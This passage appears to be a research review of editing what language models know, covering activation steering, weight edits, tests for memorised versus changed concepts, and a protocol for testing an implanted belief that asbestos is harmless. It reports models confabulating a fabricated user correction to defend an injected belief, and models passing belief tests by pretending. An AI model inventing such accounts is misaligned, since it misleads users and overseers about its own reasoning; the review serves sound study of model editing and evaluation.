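The sum covers all concepts c, p(f | c) is the share of people who named feature f for concept c, and N is the number of concepts for which anyone named f₁. The researchers kept pairs with a probability above 0.1 and used 5,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. They assigned each pair to a concept that had neither feature, added one feature, and measured how the probability of the other changed. For comparison, they put the new feature in the prompt instead.

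The table gives the average changes in percentage points. The correlations compare the model's probabilities with those from the human data.

| | Unedited model | Feature in the prompt | REMEDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in features that go with the new one | – | 0.4 | 7.1 |
| Correlation with people on those features | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Change in the concept's original features | – | 0.0 | 0.5 |
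| Correlation with people on the original features | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Change in random features | – | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The prompt had almost no effect on related features, while REMEDI made them noticeably more likely and barely affected random features. The original features changed little on average, but some became more likely and others less. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the ones that became less likely conflict with the new feature, as being edible conflicts with being made of metal. The lower correlation with human data fits this explanation, but it could also mean that the model had become worse at describing olives.

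REMEDI's training makes the main result less surprising. For each training pair, the researchers added the first feature and adjusted REMEDI until the model was more likely to produce the second. REMEDI therefore learned to cause the same kind of spread from one feature to another that the test measured. The test pairs were new, but a feature such as "made of metal" could have appeared in training with a different partner. The experiment shows that a single learned formula can bring in the right associations for many features, but not that these associations follow automatically from any edit to the state.

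REMEDI edits could also change more than intended. When the researchers edited the mathematician Leonhard Euler to work in opera, GPT-J's output gave his birthplace as Venice, a sensible guess for an opera composer. When they edited Wiener schnitzel to come from Japan, GPT-J described it as an anime series. On a standard set of fact edits, GPT-J's descriptions of edited subjects resembled its original descriptions less after REMEDI (a score of 25) than with the new fact in the prompt (40). One possible reason is that the added vector, in both the fact and the concept experiments, was several times larger than the state it changed, and so may have overwhelmed much of the information already there. In the same way, an edit to make asbestos harmless might also remove the fact that it resists fire.

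Another of their experiments bears on the claim that information from training and from the prompt ends up in the same form. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J a sentence from a person's biography and asked for the person's occupation. It was right 55 per cent of the time, and 71 per cent when REMEDI also wrote the content of the sentence into the state for the person's name. REMEDI worked here even though they had trained it only on prompts with no biography. But with Llama 2 13B, which already used the biography better, accuracy rose only from 71 to 72 per cent. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 could handle most of their prompts without help, so REMEDI's advantage over prompting may be due more to GPT-J's limitations than to where the edit is made.

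### Changing a step that the model never writes down

There is better evidence from recent models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for signs of disbelief. The lens assigns a vector to every word in the model's vocabulary. To compute these vectors, the researchers measure how a small change to the state at a middle layer affects the final state, for the same token and all later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

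J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

For each word, combining J with the weights that turn final states into words gives the direction in the middle layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later. Averaging over texts separates this general tendency from the word's role in any one text.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider vector for the ant vector, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. The edit contained nothing about legs, so the new answer drew on information about ants already in the model.

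They repeated this with 50 questions of the same kind, each time swapping in a random alternative from the same category. The answer matching the alternative became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The vector for "ant" might partly encode the answer, "6", in which case the model would not need to reason at all. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The animal swap worked about 17 per cent earlier in the network than the answer swap, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

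Changing a concept should change the answers to many different questions, and the researchers tested this too. They replaced France with China in the same way for every question, and the model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives this example and adds the currency. The average result was much weaker. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers. It tended to fail when the original concept's vector was only weakly present in the state, which suggests that the model was using another representation that the swap didn't change.

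### What the swap does not reach

The same researchers found tasks in which a model uses a piece of information, but editing that information in its internal state doesn't change its output. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal state. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. The results were similar across eight passages.

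Another test used line length. The model gave the length of a line in one passage as 46 characters. After a swap that moved counts in the forties to the sixties, it gave 65, and its answer for the first letter of the count changed from F to S. But when it continued the passage, it broke its lines in the same place as before the swap.

The idea of surface compliance only partly fits these results. The swap changed inferences that nobody had edited as well as the memorised answer, but the model's routine writing still followed the old information. Similarly, a model whose concept of asbestos had been edited might conclude that a renovator needs no respirator but still include the usual asbestos warning in a renovation guide, because such guides nearly always contain it.

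The researchers call the unaffected tasks "automatic". They also removed the ten most active word vectors at each token, across a range of layers. Anthropic reports that the model could still write fluently and find facts in a passage, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero. However, the researchers suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't depend on these vectors. The claim that automatic tasks escape the edit would then be true by definition, so it couldn't predict which of a model's uses of a concept an edit will miss.

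The lens covers only words that the model stores as a single token, and "asbestos" may not be a single token in every model. A swap may also fail because the word's vector is a poor match for the model's concept.

### Editing how the parts fit together

Adding up concept vectors has an obvious weakness, which is that "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same concepts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, propose that a model's state also records the position of each item. In their terms, every item is a filler, such as "cats", and every position is a role, such as the subject of the sentence. Their method, DISCOVER, learns vectors for both and approximates the model's state as:

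h ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a filler and rᵢ is the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a term that represents their pairing. W and b convert the sum of these terms into a state of the right size. An editor can subtract the term for one pairing and add the term for another.

McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. In one test the model read "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the edit moved "polite" from the object to the subject. The model then behaved as though it had read about polite economists. In another, the edit changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, and the model's answer changed from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected answer 90.3 per cent of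 the time on average.

This rate is much higher than in the swaps on Claude, but the edits are easier in one respect. The expected answer is the one GPT-OSS should give for a different input sentence. The edit therefore amounts to changing the input, and what the model has learned about 8 or politeness stays the same.

The experiments still bear on where to make an edit. The state for each token also carries information about earlier tokens, so McCoy and colleagues edited every token and layer that their formula said the change should affect. Editing only the token in question worked almost as well for replacing one item with another, but much worse for moving an item to a new role. If a model also spreads the relation between a material and its dangers across tokens, an edit confined to the word "asbestos" could miss part of it. McCoy and colleagues did not test relations of that kind.

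They also tested whether the formula did more than reproduce a table of pairings. They fitted it to the states of several models while leaving out certain combinations, such as a particular word as the third item in a list. In most cases, the formula predicted the missing combinations far better than a table could have. This suggests that these models combine items and positions systematically, which is necessary for an edit to work in untested sentences.

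### An injected request that models defend

A change to a model's internal state can be much harder to dislodge than a false claim in the prompt. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) asked models for something simple, such as a haiku about a cellphone, and changed their internal state so that they acted as if the request had been about something else, such as a quark.

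To make the vector, Ou gave the model a request for a haiku about a quark and recorded its state over the last few tokens of the prompt, just before it began to write. Ou averaged these states at each layer and removed the part they shared with other prompts. Ou then gave the model the cellphone request and added the vector to its state over the last few tokens of that prompt. The intervention stopped before the model wrote anything. The experiment used eight topics that are unusual for haikus, each paired with another, and six open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

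When asked to repeat their request word for word, the models named the injected topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Ou scored the haikus of four of the models, and 95 of 96 were about the injected topic. As a control, Ou injected a vector for a different topic. A 7-billion-parameter model then gave words for the original injected topic an average probability of 0.05, compared with 0.84 under the matching vector. So the effect depended on the particular topic, not just on disturbing the model.

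Ou then added warnings to the prompt. The table gives the subjects of the haikus in per cent, with 96 haikus in each row.

| Warning in the prompt | Injected topic only | Both topics | True topic only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Names the true topic | 92 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Asks the model to re-read the request | 77 | 13 | 4 | 6 |
| Says vaguely that something is off | 80 | 10 | 4 | 5 |

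Even when a warning named the true topic, the models almost never returned to it. Their reasoning sometimes included a made-up user mistake that accounted for the contradiction. For example, when "antibiotic" was injected into a model given a request about a quark, its reasoning stated that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected this to antibiotics. For one 7-billion-parameter model, such stories appeared in 8 per cent of responses to the vague warning and 46 per cent of responses to the explicit one. The remaining responses stayed on the injected topic without giving a reason.

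The vector might have garbled the warning, since it affected the tokens at the end of the prompt. To rule this out, Ou put the warning earlier and confined the injection to a neutral instruction after it. In seven of eight cases, the model still misquoted the topic in the warning. When Ou put the competing request in plain text instead of injecting it, the same warning corrected the model.

Ou describes the result as a change in the model's belief about its request. That is fair, judging by how the models answered and acted, but the belief is about the conversation. The model's concepts stay the same, and it writes about quarks using what it already knew about them. The vector also comes from a complete request, just before the model answers, so it probably contains a plan to write a quark haiku as well as the idea of a quark. Injecting only the claim that asbestos is harmless might produce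 a much weaker defence of that claim.

The study has a single author, and one model without reasoning training showed the effect only weakly. Larger models may respond differently. In the Anthropic experiments, a Claude model told that a thought might have been injected usually named the right one. Ou suggests that models in such experiments can compare the added concept with an intact request, whereas the edit in this study overwrites the request, so the model has nothing to compare the concept with.

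### Some vectors work much better than others

Ou also tried to get the same result with an ordinary steering vector made from contrasting texts. At low strength, the haiku stayed on the true topic. Of 32 settings strong enough to force the injected topic, 26 made the model repeat itself, and none produced both a coherent haiku on that topic and a matching account of the request. With only this vector, the experiment would have wrongly suggested that such an edit was impossible.

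The Anthropic researchers tested which part of a concept's vector affects the model's answers. For each unspoken step in the reasoning, such as "spider", they averaged the model's states over prompts that implied it. They split the resulting vector into a part made from a few word vectors, which accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of its variance, and a much larger remainder. Swapping only the small part changed the answer to the expected one in 61 per cent of 90 questions, while swapping only the remainder did so in 28 per cent. The 28 per cent fell to 6 per cent when they prevented the remainder from reactivating the word vectors in later layers. Most of what the state contains about a concept therefore seems to play little part in this kind of reasoning, so an editor could change nearly all of it without much effect on the model's conclusions.

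*Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison. It tests two indirect methods, finetuning and editing individual neurons, against two that put a concept's direction straight into the state. The direct methods are a steering vector and a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that learns to rewrite a state as the sum of a few directions from a very large set, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts.

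The sparse autoencoder made the most reliable edits. It also generalised more like people's understanding of the concepts, whereas neuron editing tended to depend on patterns in the text. The two direct methods had many affected neurons in common, and so did the two indirect methods. This gives the fourth view some support because it suggests that direct edits do something different from training. But Han and colleagues use "concept editing" for any control over specific concepts in a model, so a reliable edit by their standard need not change what a concept implies. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* cites evidence that how easy a direction is to interpret only weakly predicts how useful it is for steering.

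### One run at a time

An activation intervention does not change the weights, so the next conversation starts with the old concept. Its effects can last within one conversation, and Ou's models kept to the injected topic after the intervention stopped. In further tests, Ou injected an instruction about the language or format of the answer. A later message stating the true request corrected the output, but the model's reasoning treated this as the user having changed their mind.

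An edit can be useful because it is temporary. In the fact edits of Hernandez and colleagues, REMEDI left every answer about neighbouring subjects unchanged, while ROME changed about a fifth of them. But REMEDI scored perfectly because the researchers applied it only to the subject they wanted to change, and a prompt stating the new fact also scored 100 per cent. Someone still has to decide when to apply the edit, just as someone has to decide when to add a stored fact to a prompt.

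An operator could apply the same vector in every conversation, or try to write its effect into the weights. *Steer2Edit* (2026) does the latter by converting a steering vector into rank-one changes to selected parts of the network. With performance on other tasks held equal, it beat the best steering method by 17.2 per cent on safety and 9.8 per cent on truthfulness. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) offers a proof that vector and matrix updates can reproduce the effect of a prompt. So editing weights is not sharply distinct from steering or prompting, and the impermanence of steering is partly an engineering problem. But safety and truthfulness are broad tendencies, and improving them doesn't show that a permanent edit can redefine one material and also change what the model concludes from the new definition.

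The Anthropic researchers also changed the state through training. They trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, and vectors for words such as "honest" appeared in its state. Removing those vectors undid most of the improvement. This suggests that training a model on what it would say about a subject can affect how it acts when nobody asks, although the subject here was the model's own conduct rather than a fact about the world.

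Most of these experiments replace one known item with another, which may be a harder problem to get around. Exchanging a spider for an ant works because the model already has a complete concept of an ant. No familiar material is harmless but otherwise exactly like asbestos. Exchanging asbestos for cotton would remove the cancer risk, but the model would then treat the material as flammable and advise against putting it around a kiln, as it should for cotton. A concept edit has to change one property and whatever depends on it, while keeping the rest. The metal olive experiment comes closest to that, but it used a small model from 2021 and measured associations between features, not decisions.

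Interventions do have one advantage in the case of the potter who asks how to insulate a kiln without mentioning asbestos. The spider experiment shows that an edit can act on a concept the model uses without naming, so an edit could affect the model's reasoning if it considered asbestos and rejected it without writing the word. If the model never considers asbestos, exchanging vectors would have almost no effect.

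## How to tell a changed concept from a memorised answer

All four views rely on tests, and a model that has only memorised a sentence can pass many of them. Some researchers have made the tests harder by creating conditions in which the older knowledge could return. Others ask the model about consequences of the edit that they deliberately left out of training.

### Putting the old answer beside the new one

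Standard scoring uses an open question, which doesn't show the model its old answer. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* uses a multiple-choice question instead. The options are the model's answer before the edit, the edited answer and, in one version, "I am uncertain". The paper defines surface compliance as writing the new answer to the open question but failing to choose it from the list. For example, one edited model wrote that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe" but chose its old answer, "New Gods", when the options included both.

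The researchers edited 1,000 facts in Llama 3 8B with AlphaEdit and two newer methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit. RLEdit uses reinforcement learning to learn how to change the weights, while UltraEdit needs no training. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer, as a percentage. On the lenient test, the model receives each correct word before predicting the next.

| Method | Lenient open question | Open question without help | Multiple choice |
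|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.7 | 18.1 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 37.3 |

The methods ranked the same on multiple choice as on the lenient test, but the differences between them were larger. AlphaEdit led UltraEdit by 6 points on the lenient test and by 42 on multiple choice, where UltraEdit scored barely above the unedited model. (The paper's text puts RLEdit and UltraEdit below the unedited model, perhaps because it describes the version with the "uncertain" option.) AlphaEdit did about as well on multiple choice as on open questions, so not all weight edits show surface compliance.

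These edits were also easier than an asbestos edit in one respect, because the new answers were generally true. In a printed example, the old answer about who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene was wrong because the model that gave it had mistaken the asteroid for a radioactive isotope. The unedited model chose the new answers a third of the time, presumably because it recognised some of them as correct, which it would not do with "harmless" for asbestos.

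The researchers then added short passages to the prompt. When the passages supported the old answer, AlphaEdit's score fell from 79.4 to 5.9 per cent, while the unedited model scored 14.0 per cent with the same passages. The drop strongly suggests that the old knowledge had survived, but it could also have other explanations. The unedited model had written the passages, and the researchers kept only those after which it repeated its original answer. Passages on unrelated subjects also roughly halved the scores of the unedited model, RLEdit and UltraEdit, so the mere presence of a passage in the prompt can lower scores considerably.

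Heavy editing can also damage a model's judgment of evidence in general. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, measured how strongly models preferred their remembered answer to one asserted in a passage, before and after editing. The edited models became worse at deciding which passages to trust, even on unedited facts. Their error rate on the most confident quarter of these decisions about unedited facts rose from 22 to 34 per cent. AlphaEdit's collapse may therefore be partly a side effect of the 1,000 edits.

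### Prompts that bring the old answer back

An old answer can return even when the prompt contains no argument for it. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, ROME edits Llama 3 8B to change the president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and the edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with Trump's name. If the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" comes first, the model completes the same sentence with Biden's name.

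Xie and colleagues tested edited models with three kinds of prefix: a question, a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, and the old answer repeated several times. After AlphaEdit edits, the summary brought back the old answer in 73 per cent of cases, the repetition in 68 per cent and the question in 35 per cent. All of these edits had passed the usual test of efficacy. These figures don't measure how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues chose the facts by editing them with ROME, MEMIT and MEND and keeping those for which a prefix restored the old answer. AlphaEdit wasn't used in the selection, but its edits still reverted more often than ROME's with two of the three prefixes.

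To find out why the edited model reverted to the old answer, Xie and colleagues examined the attention heads, the separate parts that make up each attention block. They translated each head's output into word probabilities and found that a few heads in the later layers favoured the old answer. ROME does not edit these heads. Switching them off in Llama 3 after ROME edits lowered the average probability of the old answer from 57 to 36 per cent, but raised that of the new answer only from 16 to 21 per cent. The heads therefore contribute to the reversion but do not fully explain it.

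It is less clear that the heads retrieve the old answer from the model's weights. All three prefixes contain that answer, so a head that copies words from the prompt could have the same effect. After ten repetitions of "Apple", a model with no information about Tim Cook in its weights might also say that he worked there. Repeating the name of a third company instead would help separate copying from recall.

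Another experiment by Xie and colleagues gives better evidence of stored knowledge. They trained a model to forget certain subjects, then used an automated search to find strings of text that made it answer again. These strings need not contain the answer. Removing the most important components of the heads involved lowered the probability of the forgotten answer from 54 to 29 per cent, though the experiment covered only 50 examples.

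For the asbestos edit, a user could accidentally trigger this kind of reversal by asking whether asbestos is a carcinogen before asking for renovation advice. But even a model that does not reverse under any such prompt may still recommend respirators.

### Removing the tested link from training

Testing whether an edit's consequences follow from it is harder if the editor has also trained the model on some of them. This problem arises with *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025), which adds consequences on purpose. After MEMIT replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, K-Edit looks up Sunak in a database and makes further edits, such as "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is Akshata Murty." This sentence leaves out Sunak's name so that the model has to connect it with the earlier edit.

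K-Edit improved accuracy on MQuAKE, a set of 3,000 questions that each require two to four steps. Markowitz and colleagues repeated the experiment without the links that the questions used, to test whether the extra edits had supplied the answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two old open models.

| Edits made | GPT-J 6B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT only | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| K-Edit without the tested links | 11.5 | 8.2 |
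| K-Edit with all links | 14.5 | 11.1 |

The three scores divide the gain into two parts:

generalised gain = score without the tested links − score with MEMIT only

memorised gain = score with all links − score without the tested links

Generalisation accounted for 3.4 of the 6.4 points gained on GPT-J and 2.3 of the 5.2 gained on Falcon. When GPT-J wrote out its reasoning, the memorised gain was 6.0 points on two-step questions but less than half a point on longer ones. The generalised gain was 1.9 points on two-step questions, 5.2 on three-step questions and 4.2 on four-step questions. The exact sizes of these three generalised gains are doubtful, because they average more than the 2.5 points that the paper's overall results imply. Still, memorisation clearly helped most on questions of the same length as the extra edits.

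The generalised gain may not mean that the model reasons better. The other extra edits also refer to the United Kingdom Prime Minister, and may just have made Sunak easier to recall from that phrase. Markowitz and colleagues similarly suggest that the additional edits improve the original one. The total gain was also small. The unedited GPT-J correctly answered 43 per cent of the questions about the original facts, so it could do far more of this reasoning than K-Edit produced.

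The most important control for any edit is to test the model on inferences that were left out of training. A correct answer about a consequence it was trained on shows only that the training worked. Ye and colleagues showed that the training data don't determine the other consequences, so the model can get those right only by connecting the edit to something else it has learned.

The connection may be superficial, such as an association between the word "harmless" and the answer "no", so the held-out questions need varied answers. The model must also have been able to answer them before the edit. If the unedited model cannot work out from the dangers of asbestos that a renovator needs a respirator, we can't judge the edit by whether the edited model still recommends one.

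Held-out consequences are harder to remove from synthetic documents than from a database. Someone who deletes every sentence about respirators may leave in a photograph caption describing bare-faced workers, which reveals the same consequence. It would be safer to choose the held-out consequences before generating the documents, tell the writing model to avoid them, and then search the results for anything close to them.

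### Memorising first and generalising later

A held-out test shows what a model does at one stage of its training, but an answer it has only memorised may later become useful in other ways. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) made the memorisation as shallow as they could. They had GPT-4 invent 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. They then trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on lines such as "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", where X stands for a meaningless made-up token. After 20 passes through the data, the model had learned which names went together, but nothing in the data indicated that one was the other's mother.

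In the next stage, the researchers trained the model for one pass on 50 of the pairs from each relation, this time with a real question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?". Average accuracy on new wordings of the questions rose from 36 to 76 per cent. For pairs the model had not seen in this stage, the probability of the right name rose from 0.18 to 0.79 when the question used the trained wording. The model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although all the training questions were in English.

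More memorisation led to better generalisation. For book-author pairs, accuracy on new wordings after the same short training was 35 per cent with three passes of rote learning beforehand, 89 per cent with six and 98 per cent with ten. After 20 passes of rote learning, eight further passes on one pair and one question were enough to reach 76 per cent. The same general pattern appeared in eight models with up to 14 billion parameters.

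This makes the contrast between a memorised answer and a changed concept less sharp. The model had stored the pairs by rote, and after a little training it could use them to answer questions it had never seen. Its internal state for the meaningless token also became more similar to the states for real questions about the same relation (from 0.58 to 0.71, where 1 means the same direction), but not to the states for unrelated questions.

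However, most of this is generalisation only in a narrow sense, since questions in a new wording or language still test the same fact. The results for consequences were much weaker. The researchers taught the model who was whose mother and where the children had studied, then asked questions that combined the two. Accuracy was 14 per cent after 0, 5, 10 and 15 passes of rote learning, and 36 per cent after 20, so the claim that deeper memorisation helps with such inferences depends on one result. With both facts in the prompt, the model scored 95 per cent. Accuracy on reversed questions about mothers rose from 0 to 26 per cent, but only after the second stage included reversed examples for other pairs.

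In another experiment, Wu and colleagues took 100 memorised pairs of mothers and children and trained the model to say that 50 of the mothers were abusing their children. The model extended the accusation to the other 50 mothers, while still answering the ordinary question about mothers correctly. This suggests that the model had learned the pairs as a list, to which a little training could attach almost any relation. Attaching a new phrase to a list is much easier than working out what follows from a changed property. The names were also invented, so the model had no older knowledge to overcome, whereas with asbestos it would.

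The study still matters for testing, because an edit that fails a held-out test may pass it after further finetuning. Suppose a model has memorised the claim that asbestos is harmless but still recommends respirators. If someone then finetunes it on a few examples of building work without respirators, it might also stop recommending other precautions that those examples don't mention.

### Whether there is a belief to find

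*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that a model has only a bundle of belief-like tendencies. If so, one tendency may determine its multiple-choice answers about asbestos and another its advice. Any attempt to separate a changed concept from a memorised answer seems to assume instead that the model has a single view of asbestos that a good test can reveal.

The post supports this by comparing a model finetuned on a false claim with a model given the claim in its system prompt. Their answers to multiple-choice questions about the claim barely differed, but their answers to open-ended questions differed more. When a system prompt told the model to pretend that the claim was true, the model scored 100 per cent on all four measures that Wang, Griffin and colleagues had used to detect implanted beliefs, so a model can score highly on those measures by pretending.

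Multiple choice was the harder test in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* but the easier one here, probably because the new information was in a different place. A model can easily pick a claim from a list when the claim is in its prompt, but a model with altered weights has to choose it over an answer it learned earlier. The difficulty of a test therefore doesn't depend only on the question's format.

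In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) defend a practical definition of belief, in which a system has a belief to the extent that treating it as having that belief predicts what it does. They acknowledge that this definition is hard to apply to language models, because a prompt can either change a model's belief or just make it play a role. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very difficult to make it drop the identity, but when they gave it elaborate fictional roles, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always worked. They argue that training on synthetic documents does not avoid the problem, since researchers have to check an implanted belief in the same ways as any other.

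A chatbot's statements and actions are hard to separate because it produces only text in an ordinary conversation. If a builder says that asbestos is harmless but puts on a respirator before touching it, the respirator is better evidence of what the builder believes than the statement. A model that can order equipment or schedule workers offers better evidence than a chatbot, because its actions can contradict what it says.

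None of this makes testing pointless. Suppose that a model with a changed concept passes test i with probability cᵢ, and one with a memorised answer passes with probability mᵢ. If the tests are independent, passing all of them changes the odds as follows:

odds of a changed concept after the tests = odds before × (c₁/m₁) × (c₂/m₂) × …

Suppose a model passes each of three tests with probability 0.8 if its concept has changed and 0.4 if it has only memorised an answer. If the tests are independent, passing all three multiplies the odds of a changed concept over a memorised answer by eight. But if the same flaw affects every test, such as giving credit for pretending, the last two add almost nothing and the odds only double. One multiple-choice question, one building plan and one argument with a sceptical user are therefore better evidence than five multiple-choice questions.

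*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) similarly proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as joint conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. It cites experiments in which one condition alone was unreliable. When an edit implants a falsehood, the accuracy condition needs adjusting, because a suitable representation should mark the edited claim as true while still marking ordinary claims correctly.

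Even many passed tests cover only some of a concept's consequences. Yiling Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that knowing the mechanism behind a success can justify claims about untested cases, as long as they meet the conditions under which the mechanism works. If researchers could show that the same changed representation of asbestos altered several different decisions, they would have some reason to expect it to alter others.

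If a concept is a bundle, an edit can also change only part of it, a result that neither "changed" nor "memorised" describes. For example, an edit might change the model's advice about renovation but not its advice about health, so a separate score for each topic is more useful than an average.

### A protocol for the asbestos edit

To test the asbestos edit, an experimenter could list perhaps 40 consequences of asbestos being harmless, pair them by difficulty, and include one from each pair, chosen at random, in training. The difference between the model's scores on the trained and held-out consequences would then estimate how much it had memorised. The experimenter should also run the same tests on the unedited model, with and without an instruction to pretend that asbestos is harmless.

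| Test | Example | Result if the concept has changed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out inference | Does a retired asbestos miner need lung scans because of the dust at work? | not because of the asbestos | a coal miner, for whom the advice should stay the same |
| Decision | Plan the work and order supplies for stripping old lagging from pipes in a 1950s boiler room | no equipment to protect against the fibre | a job involving lead paint |
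| Challenge | A doctor's letter blames asbestos for a patient's cancer | the model disputes the cause | a sound correction of an ordinary mistake, which the model should accept |
| Reversal | Do the harmless fibres include asbestos? | yes | erionite, another fibrous mineral that causes cancer |
| Locality | Does asbestos resist fire? | yes, as before | tests of general ability before and after the edit |
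| Internal measure | Remove the direction that represents asbestos as harmless while the model plans the boiler-room job | the precautions return | removal of an unrelated direction of the same size |

The held-out questions should include some whose answer is "yes" under the changed concept, such as whether a school can use a classroom the day after an asbestos ceiling tile breaks. This avoids the weakness of Instance Change, which counts any "no" as a success. For multiple-choice questions, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses four options: the old answer, the new one, an unrelated one and "uncertain". A model that the edit has only confused will often choose one of the last two.

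The decision task works best if the request never mentions asbestos and the model has to place the order itself. Graders should accept a plan that follows asbestos regulations for legal reasons, but not one that warns of cancer. They should also read the model's reasons, since it may have chosen a cheap crew because the budget was small.

To challenge the edited model, the experimenter can add a passage that the unedited model wrote about the dangers of asbestos, and a prefix asking whether asbestos is a carcinogen. Robustness to such challenges is one part of belief depth, but it is evidence for the edit only if the edited model keeps its answer for longer than the copy told to pretend. The control checks whether the edited model now resists challenges on every subject.

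A locality test made up only of unrelated questions can miss serious damage. Anand found that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and editing method scored no better than guessing on a general knowledge exam, although every edit still succeeded and the locality test showed no damage. A single edit should do much less harm, but training on a large set of synthetic documents might not, so the locality test also needs a general exam and some questions about which of two conflicting passages to trust.

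The internal measure is the least settled part. An experimenter first has to find a direction that represents asbestos as harmless, then remove it to check whether the model uses it. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that such training can make probes less reliable, so an experimenter who finds the direction with a probe should test that probe on unrelated statements both before and after the edit.

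If the edited model fails on the held-out half, it is worth finetuning both the edited and unedited models on the same two or three missing consequences and comparing how quickly each learns the rest. Faster learning in the edited model would mean that the memorised sentence had made the other consequences easier to learn, even though it had not changed the model's answers about them before this finetuning.

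## What decides how far an edit spreads

A held-out test needs correct answers to score against, and for a concept edit those answers are open to dispute. In the asbestos protocol, the correct response for an edited model was to contradict a doctor who blames asbestos for a patient's cancer. That response is right under some explanations of why asbestos would be harmless and wrong under others. A model can therefore miss an edit's consequences because its weights cannot encode them, or only appear to miss them because nobody has settled what they are.

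### What ought to follow

In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that an edit does not determine which other beliefs a model should revise. Suppose a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit gives no reason to prefer any of these.

The asbestos edit has the same gap. If asbestos is harmless, the medical studies may have been wrong, or they may have been right and manufacturers now treat the fibre so that it releases no dangerous dust. The trained sentence is true of today's asbestos in both cases, but the answers to other questions differ.

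| Question | The studies were wrong | The material changed |
|---|---|---|
| Is asbestos bought today safe to saw? | yes | yes |
| Did asbestos kill shipyard workers in the 1950s? | no | yes |
| Does lagging from a 1950s boiler room call for a respirator? | not because of the asbestos | yes |
| Should we doubt similar studies of silica dust? | perhaps | no |

Philosophers have studied this problem for decades as belief revision. In the classical theory, a person who learns something that contradicts their beliefs should give up the beliefs that explain least. Medical findings about asbestos explain many deaths, so this rule seems to favour the second column, where the old lagging is as dangerous as ever. An editor who had the first column in mind would mark that answer as a failed edit. Hase and colleagues note that no theory of which beliefs to give up is generally accepted.

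They take Bayesian reasoning as their standard instead. A Bayesian reasoner gives every claim a probability, so it can keep several explanations open and weigh them:

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | explanation) × P(explanation | edit)

Suppose that, after the edit, a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the explanation that the studies were wrong and 0.3 to the explanation that the material changed. The chance that the old lagging is carcinogenic is then 30 per cent, which is ample reason to wear a respirator. The edit has fully succeeded, but a grader would take the model's advice to wear a respirator as a sign of surface compliance.

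The probabilities also depend on the model's prior beliefs. A model that already rated regulators as unreliable could reasonably move further towards the first column than one that rated them as reliable. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier editing work that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its conclusions.

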